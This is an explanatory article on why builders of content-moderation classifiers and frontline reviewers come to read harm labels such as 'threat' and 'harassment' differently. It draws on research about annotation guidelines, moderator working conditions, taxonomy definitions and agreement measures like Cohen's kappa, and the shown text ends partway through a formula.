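# Harm category labels: how classifier builders and frontline reviewers come to read them differently, and what follows

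## What a harm label is and who handles it

A harm label is the name of a category of harmful content or event, such as "harassment", "threat" or "accidental injury", attached to a particular item, such as a post, a video, a report to a child protection agency or a patient's record. Platforms use harm labels to decide what to take down, and hospitals use them to record why a patient came in. A system's taxonomy is its full list of labels and their definitions. On large platforms, classifiers attach many of the labels. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to estimate whether a new item belongs to a category, and it flags the item if so.

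Two groups depend on the same label. Builders write the taxonomy, collect the examples and train the classifier. Frontline reviewers, who may be content moderators, police investigators or hospital staff, decide what to do about the labelled items. The groups often work in different countries and for different employers, and they can come to use the same word for different sets of things. A definitional mismatch exists when one group regularly counts items that the other regularly leaves out, which is a separate problem from scattered mistakes.

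On a hypothetical platform, classifier builders apply the label "threat" to any statement of intended violence, while reviewers apply it only to credible ones. Before an online match, a player tells a friend, "I'm going to kill you tonight." A man writes to his former partner that he will be at her door on Friday with a knife. Both groups understand the messages correctly, but the builders label both as threats and the reviewers label only the second. The builders would label every message that the reviewers consider a threat, so a test containing only credible threats would never reveal that the two groups use the label differently.

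### From policy to guideline

At a small company the people who write the taxonomy also apply it. *Policy Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes weekly "edge cases" meetings at such companies, where moderators and policy writers go over items that the existing rules did not settle. Facebook and YouTube follow what the researcher Robyn Caplan calls the industrial model, in which a separate policy team writes the rules and large numbers of reviewers, often spread over many locations, enforce them.

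Policy writers at a company of that size work from an idea of the harm, the advice of outside experts and the hard cases that reach them. They know much less about an ordinary day in the queue. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, reports on six workshops with 33 practitioners, including policy, research and engineering staff from the large platforms. Those from industry said that their colleagues had little access to moderators' daily experience and hardly considered it when making policy. They also said that companies want wording that will work in every country and put off as few customers as possible, which in their view makes the rules vague. The workshops took place in the summer of 2022, and Blackwell notes that the most precarious workers, such as outsourced moderators, were largely missing, so this is mostly testimony about moderators from people who work near them.

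A policy is too general to apply directly to a post, so somebody has to turn it into a labelling guideline, the written instructions that tell annotators or reviewers when a label applies. The policy expresses what the company considers harmful, and the guideline breaks that down into steps, because reviewers relying on intuition would decide differently. The steps may depart slightly or substantially from the policy's intent, a difference that one of Blackwell's participants called "the gap between policy and protocol".

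A label may also have more than one guideline. According to TSPA, companies tend to write much simpler policy for machines than for people because automated systems typically cannot review content with nuance or context. On the invented platform, the machine's guideline for "threat" might be a single sentence about stated intent, while the reviewers' guideline is a page covering jokes, song lyrics, named targets and dates. This difference has probably narrowed, since the newest classifiers are language models that take the policy text as part of their input.

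### From guideline to training labels

A classifier needs labelled examples, which people called annotators supply. An annotator's decision goes into a data set, and nobody removes a post or calls the police because of it.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how this work runs at Meta, where they built the classifiers. Policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples, which define the standard. Policy teams then train a group of "expert reviewers", which typically takes a couple of months. Despite their title, these reviewers are annotators in the sense just given, because they produce labels for training. Once trained, they produce a few hundred labels a week. The labels often need several rounds of feedback and correction, each of which adds several weeks. Getting from a few hundred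 examples to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold.

So the annotators' task is to reproduce the policy makers' standard, and the correction rounds bring them back to it when they drift. The policy makers' answers are the reference labels, the ones treated as correct when measuring accuracy. Because collecting labels is slow, the policy can change partway through. If the policy on threats changes in the fourth month, part of the training set will follow the old rule and part the new one, unless somebody relabels the earlier examples.

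The annotators are changing too. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes companies replacing workers who do basic classification with specialists, and cites an Economist report that advertisements for annotators with doctorates are now fairly common. Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya without work.

### The classifier and its threshold

Liu and colleagues treat moderation as a question of probability: given a piece of content and a policy, how likely is it that the content violates the policy? The input to their model, q, is a task instruction, the policy and the content joined together. In their sample prompt the content comes with the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model produces a chain of reasoning, a yes or no, and a probability. The system then flags the item if

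P(violation | q) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

Engineers set the threshold τ on a separate batch of labelled items to meet a target for precision, for recall, or for errors weighted by how serious they are. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags. Raising τ usually improves precision but lowers recall.

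Here, "really belong" means that the reference label is positive, so on the invented platform the flag on the player's joke counts toward the builders' precision as a success. The builders can't get to the reviewers' meaning by raising the threshold, because the probability concerns whether a message states an intention of violence and has no necessary connection with whether the sender means it. The joke is blunt and may well score higher than a veiled message from somebody dangerous. Nothing outside the labels would reveal this. Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no "safety compiler" that could check a model's reasoning the way a compiler tests a programmer's code.

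A former product manager at Facebook and Twitter told Blackwell that performance reviews at Facebook favoured new features and large engineering projects. She considered work with the outsourcing sites essential, but it was slow and earned little credit.

### The review queue

Some flags lead to automatic action, and others put the item in a queue for a person. The queue is not a representative sample of what people post. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, explains that the cases left for human moderators after algorithmic filtering are often the most complex and distressing. A data science manager at Twitter gave Blackwell much the same account, saying that people get the items that algorithms handle badly, which are also the ones where the guidelines need the most interpretation. Annotators who learned the label on representative examples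 therefore see a different mix of items from the reviewers who apply it to the queue.

The share of cases left to human reviewers is also shrinking. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. People would design, train and evaluate the systems and keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The Financial Times reported, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

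Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well this works. In November, employees told the Guardian that some teams had half their former staff and that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English (reported in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. Counting mistakes requires treating somebody's answer as correct, so the count cannot settle a disagreement about what the label should cover.

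### The reviewer's decision

Platforms such as Meta and TikTok generally pay intermediary firms to supply moderators rather than employing them directly, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) describes. This separates the moderators from the company whose rules they apply. What a moderator can see depends on the review tool, which may not display everything relevant. This is a minor problem for most labels but a bigger one for "threat" in the reviewers' sense, because credibility depends on who the two people are to each other, what they wrote last week and whether the sender knows the recipient's address.

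Moderators have little time for each decision. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India about how they reach decisions. The University of Queensland's summary of the study, *Judgement call* (2025), puts the usual load at around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each. A moderator who never paused would have about 19 seconds per item. Workers in Colombia and Kenya reported lower figures, 7 to 12 seconds a case and 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Those figures do not add up to a full shift of reviewing, so the seconds may describe the required pace rather than the average.

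Within those seconds the moderator has to recall the guideline, which is long, often confidential and subject to change. A moderator in Colombia, quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, complained of being pressed to go faster and punished for missing a quality standard "which changes every month". Training is thin. Chatterjee's own article on the study, reproduced in Glasswings' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), describes "vague training" followed by an expectation of at least 95 percent accuracy. The contrast with the couple of months that Meta's policy teams spend on the annotators is striking, though the two accounts come from different workplaces and nobody has compared the training directly.

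Pay depends on both speed and accuracy. According to Altiorem, bonuses can make up as much as 70 percent of a moderator's earnings. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reports a Kenyan worker's account that disagreements with automated quality assessments could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Accuracy here means giving the answer the assessment expects. A reviewer on the invented platform who clears the player's joke may think the decision obvious and still lose money if the quality check follows the builders' definition.

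The number of steps an action takes in the review tool can affect which action moderators choose. On some platforms in the Indian study, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, and moderators were more likely to remove it. One moderator, quoted in NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, would "never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". A decision recorded under those conditions partly reflects what the moderator thought of the post and partly the time pressure they were under.

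Much of this evidence is testimony, some gathered by a trade union and campaigning organisations, and 16 interviews cannot show how common a practice is. But the accounts from India, Kenya and Colombia agree on the main points. They cover only commercial moderators, while investigators and hospital staff also read labels and face their own pressures.

### The decision goes back

The reviewer's decision closes the case and is often reused as data. Reviewer feedback means the decisions and comments that go back to the builders, who use them to measure or retrain the classifier. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta has moved from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on the decisions of human moderators.

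If builders receive only the reviewer's decision, they learn little about the reason for it. When a reviewer marks the player's joke "not a threat", a builder could take this to mean that the classifier misread the sentence, that the reviewer was careless, or that reviewers do not count jokes. Asking the reviewer would help, but the way the work is organised makes that hard. One of Blackwell's participants, an academic who had also worked at Twitter, said that engineers under a product manager typically build new tools with very little input from moderators. When she visited outsourcing firms, she had the impression that employees did not feel free to speak. She added that their work is so divided up that they might not understand what the tool builders were asking.

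### A boundary and a next step

Even if classifier builders and frontline reviewers communicated better, they would want different things from the label. Builders need a boundary that annotators can apply consistently and a classifier can learn, so that precision and recall are meaningful. Defining the label as "any statement of intended violence" works fairly well for them, because the evidence is mostly in the sentence. Requiring the threat to be "credible" works badly, because credibility depends on facts about the sender that may not be in the data, and two careful annotators could easily disagree about it.

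A reviewer needs to know whether to leave the message up, take it down, suspend the account or call the police. The builders' label is the same for a joke as for a serious threat involving a knife, although the two call for opposite responses.

Some real teams split the question in two. TSPA describes a common arrangement in which reviewers first apply a relatively simple policy to decide whether someone is threatening violence, and a more detailed case-by-case process then determines whether the threat is credible or imminent. This gives each judgement its own record, whereas the invented platform has one word and one field for both. If its builders adopted the reviewers' definition, annotators would have to guess at credibility from a few lines of text, and the classifier would learn their guesses. Reviewers who adopted the builders' definition would need another way to mark which of the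 two messages should go to the police.

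## How one label comes to have several meanings

On the invented platform, builders and reviewers each have one clear definition of "threat", and anyone who compared the two would see the difference. At a real company, one category may have several written definitions, each with gaps that readers fill in their own way. People who share a definition may still look at different parts of the item or answer different questions about it.

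### Several documents for one category

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe how "harassment" came to have several meanings at Cisco AI Defense, which sells safeguards for AI systems. The public version of its taxonomy, which applies to conversations between people and chatbots, described harassment in two paragraphs. The human review team kept a much more detailed workbook, with rulings on awkward cases such as criticism at work, remarks about public figures and users venting at the AI. The classification prompt, which contains a language model's instructions for labeling a conversation, was part of the software and had its own implicit boundaries.

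These documents contradicted one another, for example on whether criticising a public figure's job performance counts as harassment. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a scathing article about a minister's handling of a flood. If the model's prompt counts this as harassment and the reviewer's workbook does not, the model will flag the conversation and the reviewer will clear it, and both will have followed their instructions correctly. More training on the workbook would only make reviewers clear such flags more reliably.

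Berlin and Swanda think everyone who depends on a short definition fills its gaps from what they already know. Language models draw on their training data, annotators follow what their team has always done, and customer documentation writers go by the category's name. The company they describe has since merged its three documents into one long specification and recorded a ruling on each contradiction. This insider's account covers only one company and doesn't count the contradictions or the decisions they affected.

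### Short definitions and broad categories

A single document can still leave most of the difficult cases open. OpenAI's moderation service defines harassment partly as content that promotes "harassing language towards any target", so readers must already know what harassing language is to apply the definition. OpenAI also classifies hateful content about groups without protected status, such as chess players, as harassment. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, explicitly accepts responses that demean people for reasons other than sensitive personal characteristics, such as profession or political affiliation. A hateful paragraph about chess players is therefore harassment under OpenAI's definition but acceptable under AILuminate's.

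To see how much such differences matter, Berlin and Swanda compared six definitions for each of three categories. Four came from published taxonomies (OpenAI's, AILuminate's, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Nvidia's AEGIS), and the other two were Cisco's own paragraph-length definition and its full specification. One language model, GPT-5.4, used every definition to label the same 392 conversations, so only the definition varied. The conversations came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Berlin and Swanda then counted how often any two sets of labels differed, including labels from human annotators.

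For hate speech, two sources' definitions led to different labels on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000, or about one to eight of the 392. For non-violent crime, the labels differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000, or roughly 82 to 230 conversations. The rate for harassment fell in between.

Much of this is because the category is so broad. Most definitions of hate speech can state their test in one sentence, by asking whether the content attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Non-violent crime covers many offences, from copyright infringement to drug manufacture to hacking, and a one-paragraph definition can list only some of them. Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate include the illegal manufacture of firearms, while OpenAI's definition excludes content that refers to procuring a weapon. The AEGIS definition covers help with using tobacco and alcohol, which are legal for adults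 in most countries.

None of the four published definitions mentions copyright. Berlin and Swanda give the example "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" and count 100 similar cases, so two readers who differ only on whether the category covers piracy could disagree on about 255 of every 1,000 cases. Even with the full specification, which lists piracy as covered, three of the four annotators did not flag the movie request.

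The hate speech figure probably makes that label look clearer than it is. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so few of its conversations may come near the boundary. Two definitions can disagree only about items that at least one of them flags:

D ≤ p₁ + p₂,

where D is the share of items on which they disagree and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each one flags. If two definitions of hate speech each flagged 1 percent of the set, they could not disagree on more than 20 items per 1,000, however different they were. The figure for non-violent crime does show a large difference between definitions, but on a set made up of harmful requests. Ordinary conversations would contain far fewer items for the definitions to disagree about.

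Berlin and Swanda also work for a vendor whose products rely on long specifications, and the comparison supports the case for writing them. They have not released the specifications, but they print all the short definitions in full, so anyone can check that the definitions differ.

### Intent and content

Readers who agree on which acts belong to a category may still disagree about whether the label describes what someone was trying to do or what the text contains. Berlin and Swanda illustrate the difference with two chatbot users. One asks for a defamatory message about a coworker. This user has attempted harassment even if the chatbot refuses to write the message. The other asks for a summary of a public forum thread, which turns out to coordinate abuse against a real person. The summary contains harassing material, although the user didn't intend to harass anyone.

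A company whose security team investigates repeat abusers needs to know about the first user. The operator of a consumer chatbot may care only about the second case, because it wants to keep harmful text off people's screens and does not regard asking as an offence. If both used a single yes-or-no field for "harassment", each would count some of the other's correct labels as errors. Cisco's specification therefore has separate labels for intent and content.

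On social media, intent usually means the poster's state of mind. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviewed platform policies from May 2024 and found that many depended on intent. Instagram, for example, allowed people to share hate speech to challenge it if they made that intention clear. TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does attack" people for a protected attribute, so either the intention or the effect was enough.

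Wang and colleagues examined 42 papers that presented data sets of online abuse and found that only 20 mentioned intent in their annotation instructions. A classifier trained on one of the other data sets would learn from annotators who, as far as the paper shows, had no guidance on intent, which may decide the case under a platform's policy. The true number may be higher, since many papers describe their instructions only briefly. These were also public research data sets, and platforms may do better with the ones they build themselves.

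### Prompt and response

In a conversation with a chatbot, a harm label can apply to the user's prompt or the chatbot's response. Llama Guard uses one taxonomy for both, with a separate instruction about which to judge. BeaverTails, a data set of question-answer pairs, attaches one set of harm labels to each pair as a whole.

One HarmBench request is for step-by-step instructions for making nitazene, a synthetic opioid. Suppose the chatbot declines and warns about overdoses. An annotator judging the prompt would label it as crime, and one judging the response would not. An annotator judging both together has to decide whether the refusal makes the exchange harmless, and the definition of the crime category does not settle this. A rise in "criminal conversations" could therefore mean that users are making dangerous requests more often or that the chatbot is granting more of them, depending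 on what the annotators judged.

Separating the speakers still leaves intent unclear. Somebody who has received a threatening message might paste it into a chatbot and ask what to do. The prompt then contains a threat, but the user is its victim. Cisco's builders had to add a rule to their harassment specification that quoted threats do not count as harmful content when someone is reporting them.

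A chatbot that searches documents or uses other software can bring in harmful text that the user did not ask for and the model did not write. If a taxonomy has labels only for "prompt" and "response", readers have to work out where that text belongs.

### Overlapping categories

Many items fit more than one label. Berlin and Swanda's annotators were supposed to apply every label that fitted, but often behaved as if they had to choose one. Four of them were asked about a request to write an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. It met every condition for harassment in the specification, but only two marked it as harassment. Berlin and Swanda think the other two had probably thought of it as hate speech instead. They saw the same habit elsewhere when they examined all 91 cases in which the majority of the human annotators disagreed about intent with the majority of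 a panel of three language models.

Other projects require annotators to choose one label. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a test set of harmful Chinese-language content, gives each item a single primary category even where several apply. It does this to keep annotation consistent, and notes that working systems often assign one dominant category to speed up decisions. This is reasonable, but it changes what the label totals measure. If a hundred notes like the one to the classmate arrive in a month, a team that applies every fitting label will record a hundred cases of harassment. A team that must choose one label, and ranks hate speech above harassment, will record none, even if both teams define harassment identically.

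Researchers also disagree about which categories contain which. In *"HOT" ChatGPT*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) collected earlier definitions of "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic". A 2020 definition of hateful language included profanity, offensive language and toxicity. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label 3,481 comments on political news, it instead treated hateful and offensive comments as subsets of toxic ones.

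Human annotators had labelled the same comments, and their labels followed neither scheme. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 823 of these comments in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*. For 148 comments, a majority of the five annotators chose "hateful", but for 34 of those there was no majority for "toxic". Anyone who relied on the "toxic" label to find all the hateful comments would have missed those 34.

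### Missing context

Wang and colleagues give the example of someone fed up with doing the washing-up who tells another person "I'm going to kill you" if it happens again. ToxicBERT, a freely available detector, labelled the sentence both toxic and a threat. The other person would know it wasn't a real threat, and so would most people who could read the rest of the exchange. Only 15 of the 42 data set papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported giving annotators any context, such as the surrounding conversation or details about the author.

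Two people can therefore share a definition and still apply it differently because they see different amounts of context. An annotator who sees one sentence has to imagine the rest of the situation, while a reviewer who can open the thread can read it, although some review tools also hide much of the thread, as the previous section described. If annotators tend to imagine the worst and reviewers can usually see that nothing is wrong, they will disagree as consistently as if they were using conflicting definitions.

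Some guidelines at least let annotators record that context is missing. The annotation form reproduced in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) has an "I'm not sure" option for comments that could be toxic depending on the context. Hospital injury coding goes further, with default rules for records that leave out a needed fact. An annotator who can only answer "yes" or "no" must guess in these cases, and the data set stores the guess in the same form as a confident answer.

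Supplying more context would help, but Wang and colleagues point out some drawbacks. Annotators may interpret the extra material differently, so they can agree less even as they get closer to what the author meant. They also need more time for each item, and a user's history may be private.

### Whether a feature is present and whether a rule is broken

The wording of a question can change annotators' answers even when the definition and the evidence are the same. Suppose a forum bans obscene language. Its builders could ask annotators whether a comment contains obscene language and let the software apply the ban, or they could show annotators the ban and ask whether the comment breaks it. Annotators may answer these two questions differently, although logically the results should be the same.

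For an experiment reported in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. The comment guidelines, for instance, banned negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language. For each rule, they selected 2,000 images or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present.

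Participants recruited online answered one of two sets of questions. In the descriptive condition, participants did not see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Each item received labels from twenty people in each condition, giving 40,000 judgements per condition for each rule. Across all four rules, 3,373 people took part between 2020 and 2022.

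Participants found fewer violations when they knew they were judging whether a rule had been broken (the normative condition). The average gap in the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Participants in the normative condition were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features themselves. For example, fewer people described the same dog as large when they knew its size could get it banned from the building.

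Part of the gap could come from the way the researchers combined the answers. Someone who wrongly says "yes" to each of three features 5 percent of the time, independently, will produce a false violation in about 14 percent of cases (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14), while someone answering one question about the rule has only one chance to make the mistake. But this does not explain why individual features became rarer too. In a further check on part of the data, participants who went through the features before judging the violation gave much the same verdicts as those who judged first.

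To check whether people in the normative condition answered differently because they knew more about the setting, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition that asked about the features but explained the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The answers still differed from the normative ones. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave close cases the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, because wrongly finding a violation may harm someone, while wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes it. They did not test this explanation directly.

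The effect was weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. In an item-by-item comparison of the two conditions, 37.8 percent of the meals had significantly different labels, but only 3.5 percent of the comments did. At the significance threshold used, up to 5 percent of items could differ by chance, so the 3.5 percent is not evidence of an effect by itself. However, the overall distribution for comments also shifted, far too consistently to be chance. Explaining the purpose to the people judging features raised the share of significantly different comments to about 10 percent.

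The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgements about the rule. The classifiers trained on feature answers were less accurate and predicted violations too often. On average, the loss was about as large as if 20 to 40 percent of the training labels had been corrupted. For comments, training a small language model on rule judgements improved its accuracy by 5.54 percent, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.12 percent. Results in this setting varied a good deal between runs. These models are several years old, and many current classifiers take the policy itself as input. But they are still trained on people's labels, so the wording of the question people answered still matters.

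Annotators usually apply a harm label by checking whether content has certain features, while reviewers usually apply it by judging whether content breaks a rule. On the invented platform, annotators record whether a message states an intention of violence, and reviewers decide whether to act against its sender. If Balagopalan and colleagues' result carries over, the reviewers would confirm fewer threats than the annotators even if both groups had the same definition. But the study's participants were online workers judging invented rules, and professional moderators with accuracy targets might behave differently.

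### Personal opinion and written rule

An annotator can also answer a question about a feature in two ways, by giving a personal opinion or by applying somebody else's standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labelling works like a survey and is the right choice for finding out what different people consider hateful. Prescriptive labelling is meant to make the data reflect one belief, which is written down in a guideline. A platform that wants a classifier to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels.

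Röttger and colleagues showed the difference with 60 annotators in Britain, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers measured agreement partly with kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Question to the annotators | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
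| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The group with the short definition was asked about criteria instead of personal feelings, and was told that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. These annotators agreed with each other no more than those who gave personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. A company could therefore mistake its annotators' opinions for labels that follow its policy.

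The researchers chose only posts that had divided an earlier set of annotators, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher in every group. High agreement shows only that people followed the guideline in the same way. Reviewers with a different detailed guideline could agree among themselves just as well and still apply the label to different posts.

Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" for labels that record the annotator's own opinion, while Balagopalan and colleagues use it for answers about a post's features, whether the annotator relied on opinion or on a guideline. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore class both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, because the annotators say whether a post is hateful, not whether it violates a policy. The boundary is debatable, since asking whether a post "meets the criteria" comes close to asking whether it breaks a rule. But the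 two distinctions address different problems. A detailed guideline can stop annotators from using their own idea of hate speech, but they may still answer more strictly than if they were deciding whether to remove the post.

Tests of current systems have begun to separate some of these tasks. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) measures how well models apply a written policy and, separately, how well they detect harmful content without one. The second task leaves the definition of harm to the model.

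### Ready-made detectors

Many communities and researchers cannot train a classifier, so they use someone else's and adopt its definition of the harm, which may be hard to discover. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues traced the definitions behind three detectors.

The first, for offensive language, came from Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017, and their paper had more than 2,900 citations by July 2024. Their annotators sorted posts into hate speech, offensive language that was not hate speech, and neither. The annotators had a definition of hate speech but not of "offensive", so the detector learned whatever they took the word to mean. Röttger and colleagues drew their 200 posts from this data set and thought its instructions did not clearly follow either the descriptive or the prescriptive approach.

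The second detector, for hate speech, was trained on a combination of data sets in several languages whose creators had defined hate differently, so it has no single definition for a user to check. It was nevertheless used to build a web application for finding hateful content in Portuguese election manifestos.

The third detector, Perspective, comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Newspapers including *The New York Times*, *El País* and *Le Monde* have used it in their comment sections. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Annotators reading a single comment cannot see whether anyone left. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite another study, which found that tweets Perspective labelled toxic drew more replies than other tweets. A forum that adopted the detector to stop people leaving might therefore remove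 some of its liveliest arguments, although a large number of replies can also drive quieter members away.

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues studied what annotators respond to when they apply such definitions. They used the political comments described above, whose annotators had worked from definitions like those behind the three detectors. Insults and name-calling made all three labels more likely, although the annotators' definitions did not mention name-calling. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, below 0.5 for each label. Social scientists usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

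Who labelled a comment also mattered. The strongest predictor in the statistical model was how readily a comment's five annotators used the label overall. Its effect is hard to compare with those of the other predictors because it measures the difference between annotators who never use a label and annotators who always do. The study also recreated the labelling process with new annotators, and it borrowed a definition of "offensive" because the original process had none. It therefore shows how people apply such definitions but does not measure the three detectors' errors.

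Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that users cannot assume a detector finds what its name suggests. They recommend checking how the label was defined, whether annotators received that definition, and whether it contains terms that also need defining, such as "likely to make readers want to leave". A forum moderator who wants to remove hateful comments would need to find the original paper and perhaps the annotation form, and these may not be public for commercial detectors.

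Benchmarks pass on their definitions in the same way. HarmBench names seven categories but, according to Berlin and Swanda, gives no criteria for where each one ends. Promptfoo and Garak, two widely used tools for testing the safety of AI systems, include its material. A company that tests its chatbot with these tools is using HarmBench's version of each category, which it can only infer from the examples. Older detectors also remain standards of comparison. The 2026 *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* compares new models with Detoxify, the software package that includes ToxicBERT.

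Newer systems let users write their own definitions. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) reports that a language model can reliably start or stop blocking a category after a user supplies a definition or a few examples. A forum could then use its own meaning of "harassment" without training a model. But a one-line definition would leave most borderline cases to the model, and Berlin and Swanda found that models from different companies, given the same short definition, decided some of these cases differently. The forum would still depend on somebody else's training data for those decisions.

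## Measuring agreement within and between the two groups

A company can find out whether builders and reviewers use a label differently by having both groups label the same posts independently and counting how often their answers match. A builder and a reviewer may disagree about a post simply because everybody finds it hard, so the company should also compare builders with other builders and reviewers with other reviewers.

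### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two people choose the same label. It works well enough for comparing two versions of a guideline on the same posts, but it also counts agreement that happens by chance. Two annotators who toss a coin for each post will agree on about half of them. If each instead says "yes" to one post in a hundred, picked at random, they will agree on about 98 percent.

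Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two people have labelled the same items:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one person says "yes" to a share *a* of the items and the other to a share *b*, then

Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The top of the fraction is the pair's improvement on chance, and the bottom is the largest improvement they could have made. Kappa falls below 0 if they agree less often than they would by chance.

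*Harm is not Universal* (2026) lists the words researchers often use to describe kappa: slight below 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. These cut-offs are only a convention. A kappa of 0.65 may be high enough for estimating how common insults are on a forum but much too low for deciding which messages go to the police.

### Two meanings of "threat"

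On the invented platform, two builders and two reviewers label the same 1,000 posts as "threat" or "not a threat". The posts come from a search for violent language, so threats are common among them.

| Pair | Both yes | First only | Second only | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder and builder | 480 | 20 | 20 | 480 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Reviewer and reviewer | 190 | 20 | 20 | 770 | 96% | 0.88 |
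| Builder and reviewer | 200 | 300 | 10 | 490 | 69% | 0.38 |

Each builder says "yes" to 500 posts, so two builders would agree on half the posts by chance, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.92. Each reviewer says "yes" to 210, so chance agreement is 0.21² + 0.79² ≈ 0.67, and kappa is about 0.88. Both figures count as almost perfect agreement. A manager who tested only one group would conclude that people understood the label very well.

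A builder and a reviewer would also agree on 50 percent of the posts by chance, and they actually agree on only 69 percent. Their kappa is 0.38, less than half the kappa within either group, though by convention it would still count as "fair" agreement.

The direction of the disagreements helps explain them. If the builder and the reviewer shared a definition and were equally prone to scattered mistakes, each of their 310 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, so about 155 would fall on each side. A split of 300 to 10 would almost never happen by chance. McNemar's test, which uses only these two numbers, is the usual way to check this.

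A careless reviewer who shared the builders' definition but overlooked most threats would also produce a lopsided split. The second reviewer's labels make this explanation unlikely. If each reviewer had independently noticed 42 percent of the builders' 500 threats, about 88 would have been noticed by both, but they agree on 190. The reviewers are leaving out mostly the same posts, so the cause must be something they share. It is probably a narrower definition, although a review tool that hid the same context from both could have a similar effect.

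Kappa was low almost entirely because the builder applied the label more broadly than the reviewer did. Even if the builder's 500 threats had included all 210 of the reviewer's, kappa would have reached only 0.42.

An even split in disagreements, however, does not prove that two groups share a definition. Suppose only the builders counted violent song lyrics, and only the reviewers counted veiled warnings such as "I know where your son goes to school". If the two kinds of post were equally common, the disagreements would split evenly, and somebody would have to read the posts on each side to notice that the definitions differed.

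### More than two annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between only two people at a time. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item. The labels need not come from the same people each time, so it suits large projects with a changing team of labellers. It takes every pair of labels on an item, finds the share that match, and averages this over the items. The agreement expected by chance is calculated from how often each label occurs overall. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used Fleiss's kappa for 540,000 tweets, each labelled by three native speakers of the tweet's language.

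Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

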